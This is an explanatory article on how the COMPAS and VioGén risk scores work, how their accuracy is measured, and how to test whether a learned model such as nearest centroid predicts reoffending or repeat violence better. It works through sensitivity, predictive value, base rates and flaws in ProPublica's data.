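# Replacing a statistical risk score with a learned model, after COMPAS and VioGén

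## COMPAS, VioGén and how a risk score works

A risk score is a number, calculated from recorded facts by a fixed rule, that estimates how likely an event is. Insurers use such scores to price car policies. Courts, prisons and police forces use them to estimate how likely someone is to commit another crime, or to be the victim of one, and to help decide whom to detain, supervise or protect. Two well-known examples are COMPAS, which courts and prisons in the United States apply to defendants and prisoners, and VioGén, which Spanish police apply to women who report violence by a partner or former partner.

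Both instruments calculate a score by adding up weighted answers to a questionnaire. An algorithm can also derive a rule directly from the records of past cases, and an agency with an old score then has to decide whether to switch, and how to do so without leaving people less protected or wrongly detained. A safety classifier sorts messages to or from an AI system, or posts on a platform, into those to let through and those to block or review. Replacing an older classifier raises a similar problem, because the new one may miss harmful messages that the old one caught and block harmless messages that the old one let through, even if it makes fewer mistakes in total.

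### COMPAS

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, makes it. The company's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) dates the first version to 1998, but its later post, *Behind-the-Scenes*, dates it to 1996.

The version of the questionnaire that researchers have studied most has 137 items. Staff complete it from interviews, official records and the person's own answers. The items cover arrests, past violence, failures under supervision, drug use, crime among friends and relatives, schooling, work, money, housing, boredom, isolation and attitudes to crime. Most of them count only towards "needs" scales, which are separate from the risk scores and which case managers use to choose treatment and set goals. When academic critics wrote in 2018 that COMPAS predicts from 137 inputs, the company, equivant,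 replied in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the risk assessment has six.

The guide's formula for the violent recidivism (reoffending) scale has five terms: current age, age at first arrest, history of violence, history of non-compliance, and vocational and educational problems. The last three are small scales built from several answers, so up to 26 of the 137 items can affect the result, according to Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*. The general recidivism scale draws mainly on criminal record, criminal associates, drug involvement and early signs of juvenile delinquency. Northpointe built it to predict a new misdemeanour or felony within two years.

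The guide's formula multiplies each term by a weight and adds the results. The two age terms have negative weights, so the total falls as a person gets older, and they strongly affect the score. In the guide's example, a 51-year-old man who was first arrested at 33 and has several past arrests for assault and other violent or weapons offences falls in the third of ten risk bands. If he were 25 and first arrested at 16, the same history would put him in the eighth. Northpointe keeps the exact calculation secret, and the published formula may be approximate. Rudin and colleagues found that Florida data did not fit a straight-line effect of age, and the company replied that the guide's description was informal.

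The raw total means little by itself (on the violent scale it runs from about −4 to 2), so the software ranks it against a norm group, a reference sample of people whom agencies have already assessed. The lowest tenth of that group gets a 1 and the highest tenth a 10. On the risk scales, 1 to 4 counts as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. A 4 means that roughly 60% of the norm group scored higher and 30% scored lower. The score is not a probability of reoffending, and the guide warns that a low band need not mean a low risk if the norm group is very violent. The guide adds that risk assessment identifies groups and "is not about prediction at the individual level".

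COMPAS is still in wide daily use in at least one state. Staff of the Wisconsin prison and probation service completed 29,181 assessments in the year to June 2025, according to the Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *Becky Young Recidivism Reduction Annual Report* (2025), and the department spent about $1.16 million that year on the software suite that includes COMPAS. Staff use the risk level to help decide who gets a place on a programme, how much of it they get, how closely an agent supervises them and how the agent responds to a violation. Results also reach the courtroom, and a referral form from Chippewa County, Wisconsin (2025) has boxes for sending them to the district attorney and the defence lawyer. In Broward County, Florida, the sheriff's office used the scores mainly to decide whether to release or hold people before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism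 Algorithm* used the office's records for 2013 and 2014 and set off a long dispute over racial bias.

COMPAS's maker, equivant, has released a revision called COMPAS-R, after customers asked for a shorter tool with weights that staff could explain. The company's product page, *Risk Needs Assessments*, describes the new scoring as "point-additive", which makes it a simpler sum than the original COMPAS score.

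### VioGén

Spain passed a comprehensive law against gender violence in 2004, and the Interior Ministry launched VioGén under it in July 2007. By January 2025 police had used the system to carry out more than 7.1 million risk assessments for over 831,500 women, according to the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the order that sets the current police protocol. Prosecutors, judges, prisons and social services can also consult VioGén. A "case" in the system pairs one victim with one aggressor, so a woman attacked by two men has two cases.

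When police learn of an assault, an officer fills in the VPR (*Valoración Policial del Riesgo*, police risk assessment), which has 35 indicators in the version introduced in 2019. *Machine learning for risk assessment in gender-based crime* (González-Prieto, Brú and colleagues, 2021) lists some of its questions: whether there was verbal or physical abuse, whether the man used a weapon, whether the violence has grown more frequent or severe in the last six months, and whether he has a record of violence against other women. The software converts the answers into a risk level. The officer can raise that level but not lower it, as Martínez Garay, García Ortiz and colleagues explain in their account of the system up to 2024. The level is an estimate of the risk of any new act of gender violence, however minor, including a breach of a court order. Since 2019 a second calculation, the H-scale,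 has used some of the same answers to identify cases with a risk of very serious or lethal violence.

Later assessments use a different form, the VPER (*Valoración Policial de la Evolución del Riesgo*). It gives less weight to fixed facts, such as the man's police record, and more to questions about how the situation has changed since the last visit. Police complete it at set intervals and after any new incident.

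Each level comes with compulsory protection and monitoring measures, which increase with the level, and a personal safety plan for the woman. González-Prieto and colleagues describe measures ranging from periodic reports on the case to detaining the man before trial, which only a judge can order. The table shows the longest permitted gap between reviews under the old protocol, as listed by Martínez Garay and colleagues, and the distribution of active cases across levels in 2020 and late 2025. The later counts come from the Ministerio del Interior's *Sistema de seguimiento integral en los casos de Violencia de Género* (2025). By then, a new protocol had cut the five levels to four.

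| Level | Review at least every (to 2024) | Share of active cases, end of 2020 | Active cases, 31 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not appreciated (no risk found) | 90 days | 49% | level no longer in use |
| Low | 60 days | 41% | 89,006 (85%) |
| Medium | 30 days | 10% | 14,753 (14%) |
| High | 7 days | 0.7% | 988 (0.9%) |
| Extreme | 72 hours | 0.01% | 23 (0.02%) |

"High" means different things in the two systems. COMPAS is designed to place about three in ten of its norm group in the high band, while VioGén rates fewer than one in a hundred active cases as high or extreme risk.

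### From answers to a level

An invented form with five yes-or-no questions shows the arithmetic. Each "yes" adds the points beside it to the score, and each "no" adds nothing.

| Question | Points for "yes" |
|---|---|
| Did the man use or show a weapon? | 4 |
| Has the violence grown worse in the last six months? | 3 |
| Does he have a record of violence against an earlier partner? | 3 |
| Has he broken a court order? | 2 |
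| Does the woman depend on him for money? | 1 |

If x₁ to x₅ stand for the answers, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, the score is a weighted sum:

S = 4x₁ + 3x₂ + 3x₃ + 2x₄ + x₅

The score runs from 0 to 13. Cut-offs divide it into levels, say 0 to 2 for low, 3 to 5 for medium, 6 to 9 for high and 10 to 13 for extreme. A woman who answers yes to the second and third questions scores 6, which is high. If the officer had judged that the violence was not worsening, the woman would have scored 3, which is medium. Under the VioGén rules in force until 2024, that one answer would have changed the deadline for her next review from a week to a month.

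The weights and cut-offs of a risk score can be based on different evidence. González-Prieto and colleagues report that VioGén's designers weighted each answer by its observed importance, using the methods of psychological testing. To set the cut-offs, the designers used a pilot study in which experts had graded cases into the five levels. They placed the cut-offs so that the form would put the same share of cases in each level as the experts had.

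For the invented form, experts would read 200 pilot cases and grade 120 as low, 60 as medium, 16 as high and 4 as extreme risk. The designers would score the same cases with the form, rank them by score, and set the top cut-off just below the fourth-highest score, the next 16 places further down, and the last 60 places below that. The form would then rate 2% of cases as extreme because that is the share the experts graded as extreme.

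Despite the match, the four women ranked highest by the form may not be the four the experts picked out. The procedure also doesn't tie "extreme" to a particular chance of another assault, because the cut-offs are set to reproduce the experts' proportions, without using any count of later attacks. Its practical advantage is that it keeps the number of women in the costly upper levels close to what the experts thought reasonable. González-Prieto and colleagues call the shares stable over time. That description fits the upper levels better than the bottom one, whose share moved between 43% and 56% of active cases from 2016 to 2020.

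### Counting hits and misses

Judging any risk score, old or new, requires a record of what happened afterwards. For example, police might assess 1,000 cases, flag those that score above a cut-off, and count new assaults over the following year.

| | New assault | No new assault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 180 | 250 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 720 | 750 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

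The *base rate* is the share of all cases in which the event happens, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the score flags, here 70 of 100, or 70%. The *false negative rate* is the share of true cases that the score misses, here the other 30 women, or 30%. *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that the score leaves unflagged, 720 of 900, or 80%. The *false positive rate* is the share of non-cases that it flags, the remaining 20%.

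Each of those four rates is a share of the women who did, or did not, suffer the event. An officer with a flagged case doesn't yet know the outcome and needs the *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged cases in which the event happens. Here it is 70 of 250, or 28%. It depends heavily on the base rate. If the sensitivity and specificity stay the same but only 10 of the 1,000 women suffer the event, the score flags 7 of them along with 198 others, and the positive predictive value drops to about 3%. Any instrument that predicts a rare event such as homicide has this problem. *Intimate partner homicide risk assessment by police in Spain* (López-Ossorio, González-Álvarez and colleagues, 2020), for instance, reports a sensitivity of 84% and a positive predictive value of 19% for the H-scale.

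The terminology here is confusing. Machine-learning papers use "recall" for sensitivity and "precision" for positive predictive value. González-Prieto and colleagues also use "rate of false positives" for one minus the precision. In the table, that rate would be 72%, while the false positive rate in the usual sense is 20%.

The *AUC* (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. In 50,400 of them the score flags only the true case, in 5,400 it flags only the non-case, and in 34,200 the two tie, so the AUC is (50,400 + 17,100) / 90,000 = 0.75. A score with ten bands would break many of the ties. Researchers find the AUC convenient for comparing instruments because it covers every possible cut-off,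 but for the same reason it does not show whether the cut-off in use is sensible.

A risk score is *calibrated* if the predicted rate of an event matches the observed rate. If police read a flag as "28% will suffer another assault", the score in the table is calibrated overall, but it may still be miscalibrated within groups. For example, 150 of the flagged women might live in cities and 100 in villages. With 42 new assaults in the cities and 28 in the villages, a flag means 28% in both places. With 50 and 20, the total is still 70, but a flag means 33% in a city and 20% in a village, so an officer who treats the two alike misjudges the risk in at least one of them.

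### A model fitted to past cases

A learned model takes its rule from records like these. González-Prieto and colleagues worked with more than 40,000 VioGén reports. They wrote the answers in each report as a list of numbers, x, and gave each closed case a label, y, according to what came next: "No" for no further assault, "Low" for one or two, "High" for three or more. Training then means searching for the rule f whose outputs differ least from the labels over all N past cases. The usual measure of error is

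E(f) = (1/N) Σ δ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where δ measures how far an output is from the true label. In the simplest version δ is 0 for a correct output and 1 for a wrong one, which makes E the share of past cases that the rule gets wrong.

Nearest centroid, the method that did best in their tests, is simple enough to do by hand. It averages the answers of all past cases in each class and assigns a new case to the class whose average it most resembles. Here is the invented form again, with made-up records and only two classes.

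| Question | Points on the old form | "Yes" where no new assault followed | "Yes" where one followed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon | 4 | 10% | 30% | 0.2 |
| Growing worse | 3 | 20% | 70% | 0.5 |
| Earlier partner | 3 | 10% | 50% | 0.4 |
| Court order | 2 | 10% | 40% | 0.3 |
| Money | 1 | 40% | 50% | 0.1 |

The woman who scored 6 answered no, yes, yes, no, no, or (0, 1, 1, 0, 0). Her squared distance is 1.63 from the "no new assault" average and 0.84 from the "new assault" average, so the model flags her. A case is nearer the "new assault" average exactly when the sum of its answers, weighted by the differences in the last column, exceeds 0.505. Her sum is 0.9. This learned model is therefore also a weighted sum with a cut-off. The best version in González-Prieto and colleagues' tests measured distance in the same way, so the boundary between any two of its three classes has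 this form as well.

The weights are now fitted to past records. The old form gives a weapon more points than any other item, enough to put the woman at medium risk even if the man gives no other sign of danger. In the learned version, a weapon alone contributes 0.2, well below the cut-off, because in these records weapons predict another assault less well than escalation does. An assault with a weapon is more likely to kill, but the weights cannot reflect this because the labels recorded only whether another assault took place, not how severe it was.

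The distinction between an old score and a learned model is less sharp than the names suggest. According to Northpointe's guide, each item's weight in the violent scale reflects how strongly it was associated with violent reoffending in the company's study data. Rudin and colleagues report that the company has also described COMPAS as logistic regression, which is one of the four standard methods that González-Prieto and colleagues tried as machine learning. "Old" therefore refers more to a tool's place in an agency than to its mathematics. The difference is clearer with VioGén, whose cut-offs came from experts' grades. A learned model takes both its weights and its boundaries from recorded outcomes, and an agency can refit it when new outcomes come in. Some learned models also don't use a weighted sum. For example, k-nearest neighbours, another of the four methods, finds the most similar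 past cases and uses their outcome as its prediction, so there is no list of weights for an officer or a lawyer to read.

An agency can combine the old risk score with a learned model. González-Prieto and colleagues have published a proposal for such a system, which uses a *mixing weight*, μ, from 0 to 1. At 0 the police get the old VioGén level, at 1 they get the learned model's, and in between they get a blend that leans further towards the model as μ rises. The Spanish Ministry of the Interior's *Comprehensive follow-up system in cases of Gender Violence*, the official web page for VioGén, still describes it as an "actuarial risk assessment model" that combines expert knowledge with statistics.

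## Choosing the outcome and measuring the old score

An agency that wants to replace a risk score must first decide what the score should predict, then measure how well the current score predicts it. Without that baseline, nobody can tell whether a learned model is an improvement. Both tasks are hard because an agency can only count the events that reach its records, and for both COMPAS and VioGén, those events differ from the ones that judges and police care about.

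### What the records count

The general scale of COMPAS predicts new crimes, but no court or company can observe them all. In a 2009 study, Northpointe counted "a finger-printable arrest involving a charge and a filing". ProPublica took this to mean a new offence that led to a booking into jail. Its reporters left out traffic tickets, arrests for missing a court date and charges for crimes committed before the assessment. They matched scores to court records by name and date of birth, and 3.75% of the matches were wrong in a random sample of 400 cases. *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument* (Blomberg, Bales and colleagues, 2010) had used the same matching method for the county sheriff.

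Arrest is an imperfect stand-in for crime, because a burglar the police never catch counts as a success and an innocent person they arrest counts as a failure. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) points out that the measured rate may also depend on how much policing there is and how aggressive it is. If officers patrol one neighbourhood twice as heavily as another, its residents will be arrested more often for the same conduct, and a score that predicts arrest well will rank them as riskier. A validation study can't detect this, because it tests the score against the same arrests.

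VioGén's researchers use new complaints as the outcome. In *Risk factors related to intimate partner violence police recidivism in Spain*, López-Ossorio, González Álvarez and colleagues (2017) followed 6,613 new cases and looked for another complaint against the same man within six months. There was one in 7.4% of cases (490). They read the police reports on 368 of these and classed 63% of the new violence as mild and 37% as serious or very serious, so a "yes" in the data can mean anything from mild to very serious violence. The share of cases with a new complaint also rises with the length of follow-up. Across all VioGén cases from 2007 to 2015, it was 6.7% after three months, 11.5% after a year and 14.7% after two years.

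An assault also goes unrecorded if nobody reports it. The Ministerio de Igualdad's *Denuncia de la violencia en la pareja*, a chapter of Spain's 2024 survey of violence against women, found that only 26.3% of women who had suffered physical or sexual violence from a partner said they or someone else had reported it to the police or a court. The figure was 28.3% for violence by a former partner and 11.3% for violence by a current partner. The police already know about the women in VioGén, so a larger share of later assaults on them may be recorded. But if the gap between current and former partners persists among these women, the data will undercount attacks on those who are still with the man or have gone back to him.

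Unreported violence can also make a factor look protective. In the 2017 sample, women of foreign origin were 27% less likely than Spanish women to have a new complaint on file. Less violence or a greater reluctance to return to the police could explain the difference, and complaint data alone can't distinguish between them.

An agency may use an existing instrument to predict an outcome that most of its validation studies never covered. The jail in Bernalillo County, New Mexico, uses COMPAS to sort prisoners into minimum, medium and maximum security, so it needs to predict misconduct in custody. A good result for rearrest in Florida would be weak evidence that COMPAS can do this. Severson (2026), in *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a draft report for the jail, examined 40,170 bookings, of which 14.4% involved at least one infraction. Half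 the stays lasted less than a week, which left little time to break a rule, so Severson also modelled infractions per day in custody. Severson excluded another 6,784 bookings that overlapped with months for which the jail had no misconduct data, because missing records would have been counted as good behaviour.

### When protection works, the score looks wrong

When VioGén rates a woman as high risk, the police protect her, and the protection may prevent the attack that the score predicted. Her high score then counts as a false positive because no assault was recorded. A medical researcher would deal with this by leaving a control group untreated. As González-Prieto and colleagues explain, the police can't legally or ethically do that with women they believe to be in danger. A year without an assault may mean that the protection worked or that the woman was never in danger, and the researchers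 conclude that this "prevents any true validation of the model".

An example with invented figures shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose a score flags 200 of 1,000 women, and the police protect only those 200. Without that protection, 80 of the flagged women and 40 of the other 800 would be assaulted again.

| | No protection | Protection prevents half the attacks | Protection prevents seven in eight |
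|---|---|---|---|
| Assaults among 200 flagged women | 80 | 40 | 10 |
| Assaults among 800 others | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Sensitivity | 67% | 50% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 20% | 5% |

The score is the same in all three columns. In the last column, flagged and unflagged women have the same 5% rate of assault, so the score appears no better than chance, although the police used it to prevent 70 attacks. A model trained on those records would learn that the old warning signs carry no extra danger, and an agency that followed it would withdraw the protection that had prevented those attacks.

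Nobody knows which column most closely matches Spain. A court order can also increase repeat complaints, because it gives the man something new to breach, and a breach can lead to another complaint. In the 2017 study, a judicial protection measure was in place in 39% of the repeat cases. Judges presumably grant these orders where the danger is greatest, so the figure doesn't show that the orders fail.

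Detention affects COMPAS in the same way, because a defendant in jail has little chance to commit a burglary. ProPublica removed the most obvious part of this effect by leaving out time behind bars. Detention may still change how people behave after release, and Barenstein cites Cowgill's finding that longer detention before bail affects reoffending. Cowgill also compared defendants on either side of the boundaries between COMPAS bands. They have almost the same score but different labels, so the comparison isolates the label's effect. Spanish researchers could compare women just above and just below a VioGén cut-off in the same way, without taking protection from anyone. The result would hold only for women near the cut-off, and officers' power to raise a level would make the effect harder to measure.

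### The record of COMPAS

For a long time, there was little independent evidence on risk scores. ProPublica cites a 2013 review by Desmarais and Singh of 19 instruments used in the United States. For most of them, the reviewers found only one or two American validation studies, often by the tool's developers.

Northpointe's 2009 study of COMPAS reported a concordance of 68%. Concordance is similar to the AUC but takes account of when people reoffend. On its Florida data, ProPublica got 63.6% with the three bands, 66.4% with the ten-point score and 65.1% for the violent scale. By the Northpointe study's rule of thumb, 0.70 or more is satisfactory and 0.60 to 0.70 is low to moderate, so all of these figures, including the company's own, are in the lower range. More recently, equivant has argued that a growing number of independent studies put COMPAS at the 0.70 standard. On either account,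 the score ranks people better than chance but makes many mistakes.

ProPublica's best-known finding is that COMPAS predicted reoffending correctly 61% of the time and violent reoffending 20% of the time. These figures are easy to misread because they are positive predictive values. Of the people COMPAS rated medium or high risk, 61% were arrested again within two years, and of those its violence scale rated medium or high risk, 20% were arrested for a new violent crime.

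The 20% is the rate of violent rearrest among people with a medium or high score. Among people with a low score, the rate was 8%. Comparing these rates is more useful than looking at the violent scale's overall accuracy. By ProPublica's own counts, the scale classified 70% of 6,454 defendants correctly, so it was wrong about three people in ten, not four in five. A rule that rated everybody low would have been right 89% of the time, because only 11% of the defendants had a new violent arrest.

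Barenstein found a separate problem with the 61%, in how ProPublica assembled its data. The reporters had scores from 2013 and 2014 and criminal records up to 1 April 2016. To study a two-year period, they should have kept only people whom COMPAS had scored by 1 April 2014. They applied this cutoff to people with no new arrest, but kept everyone with a new arrest within two years, however recent the score. This added 998 people, all of whom had reoffended. Barenstein removed them and recalculated.

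| | ProPublica's file | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|
| People | 7,214 | 6,216 |
| New arrest within two years | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| Positive predictive value | 61% | 52% |
| Negative predictive value | 69% | 76% |
| False positive rate | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| False negative rate | 37.4% | 37.3% |
| Share classified correctly | 65.4% | 65.8% |

The negative predictive value, which is the share of unflagged people who are not arrested again, rose and the positive predictive value fell because both depend on the base rate. The false positive rate could not change, since it concerns only people without a new arrest, and Barenstein removed none of them. The false negative rate could have changed, but it held steady because the 998 extra people happened to have much the same scores as the other reoffenders (62% scored medium or high, against 63%). There was also little change in the curve from which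 researchers calculate the AUC, or in the differences in error rates between black and white defendants that had made the investigation famous.

The mistake went unnoticed for three years, although many researchers had used the data ProPublica published. Northpointe's reply to ProPublica repeated it, as did a separate rebuttal by two academics and a court official. ProPublica's file on violent crime has the same fault, so the 20% figure is probably too high as well. Many researchers have trained models on the general file. Such a model may still rank people well, but its predicted rearrest rate will average about 45%, when the correct rate is 36%.

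### The record of VioGén's main form

Published tests of the VPR give similar results across versions. *Protocol for the police gender violence risk assessment (VPR4.0)* (2019) covers 7,147 new complaints with 320 days of follow-up. Another complaint followed in 14.3% of cases, more than half of them within three months. Sensitivity was 79%, specificity 35% and the AUC 0.62. For the next version, VPR5.0, López-Ossorio and colleagues report a sensitivity of 82%, a specificity of 34% and an AUC of 0.64. The VPR5.0 figures are the developer's own, taken from a 2017 report by the Interior Ministry office that works on VioGén.

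The form has to flag many women to reach a sensitivity of 82%. The published positive and negative predictive values, 17% and 92%, imply a base rate of about 14%. In 1,000 cases, the results would look like this:

| | New complaint | No new complaint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 115 | 568 | 683 |
| Not flagged | 25 | 292 | 317 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The form flags 68% of all the women and catches 82% of the repeat cases. Flagging the same number of women at random would catch about 68% of those cases, so the form improves on chance by about 14 percentage points. A woman's estimated risk rises from 14% to 17% if she is flagged and falls to 8% if she isn't. The cut-off behind these figures must be near the bottom of the scale, presumably between "not appreciated" and "low".

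The upper levels seem to discriminate better. López-Ossorio and colleagues report 54.1% correct classification for the two highest, which apparently means that over half of the women at those levels had a new complaint. These women were under the closest protection the police offer, so their risk without it was probably even higher. However, those levels hold so few active cases that they have little effect on an average over the whole scale.

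### The H-scale and homicide

Most new complaints are about less serious violence, and a form that predicts them may not predict homicide. When López-Ossorio and colleagues tested VPR5.0 against homicides, its AUC was 0.54, with a margin of error that included 0.5, the value expected from chance. They designed the H-scale to predict homicides better using the same 35 questions, so that officers would not have to fill in a second form.

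The Spanish study used a case-control design, which compares people who suffered an event with a sample who did not. Of the 759 women killed by partners or former partners in Spain between February 2006 and September 2018, the cases were the 159 with enough information for a risk assessment. The controls were 2,000 complaints, chosen at random from the last quarter of 2016, in which nobody died.

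The team first compared the 159 killings with 600 of the controls. For each question, they calculated an odds ratio, which is the odds of a "yes" among the killings divided by the odds among the controls. A ratio above 1 means the factor was more common among the killings. Thirteen of the 35 factors had a ratio significantly above 1. The table shows five of them, followed by three factors with ratios below 1.

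| Factor | Odds ratio for homicide |
|---|---|
| The man has threatened suicide | 8.09 |
| He has money or work problems | 6.32 |
| The woman has an addiction | 5.10 |
| He has a mental disorder | 3.38 |
| He is excessively jealous | 1.51 |
| The violence has grown worse in six months | 0.67 |
| There was physical violence | 0.34 |
| The woman thinks he could kill her | 0.13 |

In the last two rows, a beating and, even more strongly, a woman's fear for her life are associated with a lower risk of being killed. This more plausibly reflects how the researchers built the two groups than a real protective effect. Every control was a complaint to the police, and complaints usually involve physical violence, but only 27.6% of the murdered women had ever reported the man. For the others, trained staff filled in the form after the death, using the files of official homicide reviews, and couldn't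 ask the woman whether she had been afraid. They also knew how the case had ended and may have looked harder for suicide threats and money troubles than an officer taking a statement would, in which case some of the high ratios are too high. López-Ossorio and colleagues attribute the missing link with earlier violence to the unreported cases and to the 22% of killings that ended in the man's suicide. A cleaner study would include only murdered women who had reported the man, but the sample has only about 44 of them, too few to support thirteen weights.

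The researchers then tried to put the new weights into the VPR. Whenever the form got better at predicting homicide, it got worse at predicting new complaints, and vice versa. This trade-off is the clearest evidence from either system that the outcome has to be chosen first. No single set of weights served both purposes, so the researchers kept homicide on a separate scale.

The H-scale ranks cases by adding up the odds ratios of whichever of the thirteen factors are present. The total isn't a probability. A total of up to 3.232 is low risk, up to 12.883 is medium, and anything more is high. Jealousy (1.507) and controlling behaviour (1.725) add up to exactly 3.232, so a man with only those two signs is still rated low risk. A suicide threat alone makes the case medium, and adding money problems makes it high.

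To test the scale, the team split the 159 killings and the remaining 1,400 controls into a development group of 936 and a validation group of 623. The scale rated 53 of the 63 killings in the validation group medium or high (a sensitivity of 84%) and 60% of the controls low (the specificity). The AUC was 0.80 (95% CI 0.74 to 0.86).

That is far better than 0.54, but the test was easier than a validation on new cases would have been. The team had already used all 159 killings in the first comparison to choose the thirteen factors and set their weights, so the scale will probably do somewhat worse on new killings. The published description of the controls probably belongs to the earlier sample from the 2017 study. The ages and nationalities match those of that study's 6,613 cases to the last decimal, even though the team submitted it in October 2016, after six months of follow-up. The homicide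 data are better than the complaint data in one respect, because most of the women had no police protection that could have altered the outcome.

### Why 19% becomes 0.1%

The H-scale's positive predictive value of 19% depends on the share of homicides in the study sample. To have enough killings to study, the researchers put together a group in which about one case in ten was a homicide, a higher share than in any police force's caseload.

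The positive predictive value for any other caseload follows from the sensitivity, the specificity and the base rate, p:

PPV = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

With p at 0.101, as in the validation group, this gives 0.085 / (0.085 + 0.360), or 0.19. If one woman in 2,000 would be killed, there would be 100 killings among 200,000 women.

| | Killed | Not killed | Total |
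|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 84 | 79,960 | 80,044 |
| Not flagged | 16 | 119,940 | 119,956 |
| Total | 100 | 199,900 | 200,000 |

The positive predictive value is 84 in 80,044, or about 0.1%. The scale flags 84% of the women who are killed, but it flags more than 950 women for each one it correctly flags.

The rate of one in 2,000 is an assumption, and probably too high. Spain had fewer than 50 killings of this kind a year when López-Ossorio and colleagues were writing, and about a quarter of the victims had reported the man. That makes about 13 a year, against roughly 60,000 active cases in VioGén, or fewer than one in 4,000.

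A stricter cut-off that flagged only the high band would be of limited help. That band contained 30 of the 63 killings in the validation group and, by subtraction, 49 of the 560 controls. If one woman in 2,000 were killed, about one in 370 of those flagged would be killed, and the scale would miss more than half of the killings.

The flag still carries information. In the example, flagged women are nearly eight times as likely to be killed as the others, which can justify a longer interview, an earlier review or a referral to a forensic specialist. López-Ossorio and colleagues propose such a referral, and they warn that specificity needs more care where a judge's decision weighs heavily on the defendant. The flag cannot justify jail, because 950 men would be jailed to stop one killing.

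### Reading a validation table

Here are the main results side by side. The row for general rearrest uses Barenstein's corrected file and shows ProPublica's concordance instead of an AUC.

| Instrument | Outcome | Base rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, general | New arrest, two years | 36% | 63% | 68% | 0.66 | 52% |
| COMPAS, violent | New violent arrest, two years | 11% | 53% | 72% | 0.65 | 20% |
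| VPR4.0 | New complaint, 320 days | 14% | 79% | 35% | 0.62 | 17% |
| VPR5.0 | New complaint, one year | about 14% | 82% | 34% | 0.64 | 17% |
| H-scale | Homicide | 10%, set by the researchers | 84% | 60% | 0.80 | 19% |

Officials most want to use the figures in the last column, but these transfer least well to other populations. VPR5.0 and the H-scale have similar figures, 17% and 19%, but the first comes from an ordinary run of complaints and the second from a sample where the homicide rate was hundreds of times too high. A reader should compare the study's base rate with that of the agency's own caseload and, if they differ, recalculate using the formula above. The negative predictive value needs the same adjustment. The H-scale's was 97% in its sample and would be 99.99% in the example of 200,000 women, but telling every woman in that example that she was safe would already be right 99.95%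 of the time.

Sensitivity, specificity and the AUC don't depend directly on the base rate, so the error in ProPublica's file didn't distort them. They can still change when the mix of cases changes. If most of the killings in a study followed no earlier complaint, its sensitivity estimate may not apply to women who have made one.

Sensitivity is also hard to interpret without the share of people flagged. VPR5.0 and the H-scale have almost the same sensitivity, but VPR5.0 flags 68% of its cases and the H-scale 44%. An agency choosing between its old score and a learned model should therefore run both on the same past cases, with the same outcome and follow-up, and have each flag the same number of people. VPR5.0 flags 683 women in every 1,000, including 115 of the 140 who will make another complaint. To improve on this, a learned model would have to identify more than 115 of the 140 while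 flagging 683 women, or identify 115 while flagging fewer.

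## Testing whether a learned model does better

Researchers must compare the old score with the learned model on past cases they held back from training. A flexible model can memorise its training cases, including coincidences that will not recur, so a good result on them proves little. The precaution of holding cases back fails if researchers try many versions of the model on those cases and report the best one, because part of its lead is then luck.

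Whether a learned model does better can also depend on the measure. In the main test against VioGén's first form, the learned model does 16% better than the old score on one measure and worse on another.

### The nearest-centroid study

González-Prieto and colleagues used 44,463 cases that women had reported to the police between October 2016 and October 2017. For each case they had 58 answers from the VPR and a count of later forms that recorded another assault. They removed demographic details and dates, trained each model on 67% of the cases and tested it on the other 33%, or about 14,700. Each model had to sort cases into the three classes described earlier, from No (no further assault) to High (three or more).

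The method that came out best was nearest centroid, which assigns a new case to the class whose average answers it most resembles. To calculate the averages, the researchers first turned each form into a list of numbers. A multiple-choice question becomes several yes-or-no entries, so 58 answers become 250 numbers. An optional extra step, called shrinkage, then moves each class average towards the average of all cases by a set amount, stopping if it gets there. Questions on which the classes barely differ drop out. Suppose 41% of all women depend on the man for money, with 40% in one class and 50% in another. If the set amount is ten points, both class averages become 41% and the question no longer affects the result. (The full method first scales each difference by how much the answers vary.)

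None of these steps depends on how many women are in each class, which matters because the High class is small. *A Twist in Intimate Partner Violence Risk Assessment Tools* (Quijano-Sánchez, Liberatore and colleagues, 2021) followed 44,655 cases from almost the same period for two years. Of these, 9,086 (20%) had a new incident, and they averaged 1.67 new incidents each, so at most about 3,000 can have had three or more.

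The other methods tested were decision trees (chains of simple questions), random forests (many trees that vote), and k-nearest neighbours. The paper's main text lists logistic regression instead of random forests but gives no results for it. These methods mostly predict the most common class, because that keeps the total number of errors low. With ten neighbours, for example, a woman is rated High only if High is the most common class among the ten most similar past cases, which almost never happens. Nearest centroid treats the three classes equally, however common each one is, so it tends to put many more women in the rare class.

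### The "police protection" measure

The researchers designed their own measure, "police protection", which adds three rates:

police protection = precision for No + F1 for Low + recall for High

Precision for No is the share of women rated No who suffer no further assault. It falls when a model gives that rating to women in danger. Recall for High is the share of the most often attacked women whom the model rates High. F1 combines precision, P, and recall, R, as 2PR / (P + R), which is low if either is low. A perfect model scores 3.

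To score VioGén in the same way, the researchers tried four conversions of its five levels into three classes. The "cautious" one counts low and medium as Low, and high and extreme as High. The "medium cautious" one differs only in counting low as No. The table shows the scores of these two and of the best version of each learned model on the held-out cases. Weighted F1 is the average of the three classes' F1 scores, weighted by class size.

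| Method | F1 for High | Weighted F1 | Police protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest centroid | 0.14 | 0.54 | 1.48 |
| K-nearest neighbours | 0.08 | 0.57 | 1.15 |
| Decision tree | 0.09 | 0.62 | 1.08 |
| Random forest | 0.08 | 0.62 | 1.06 |
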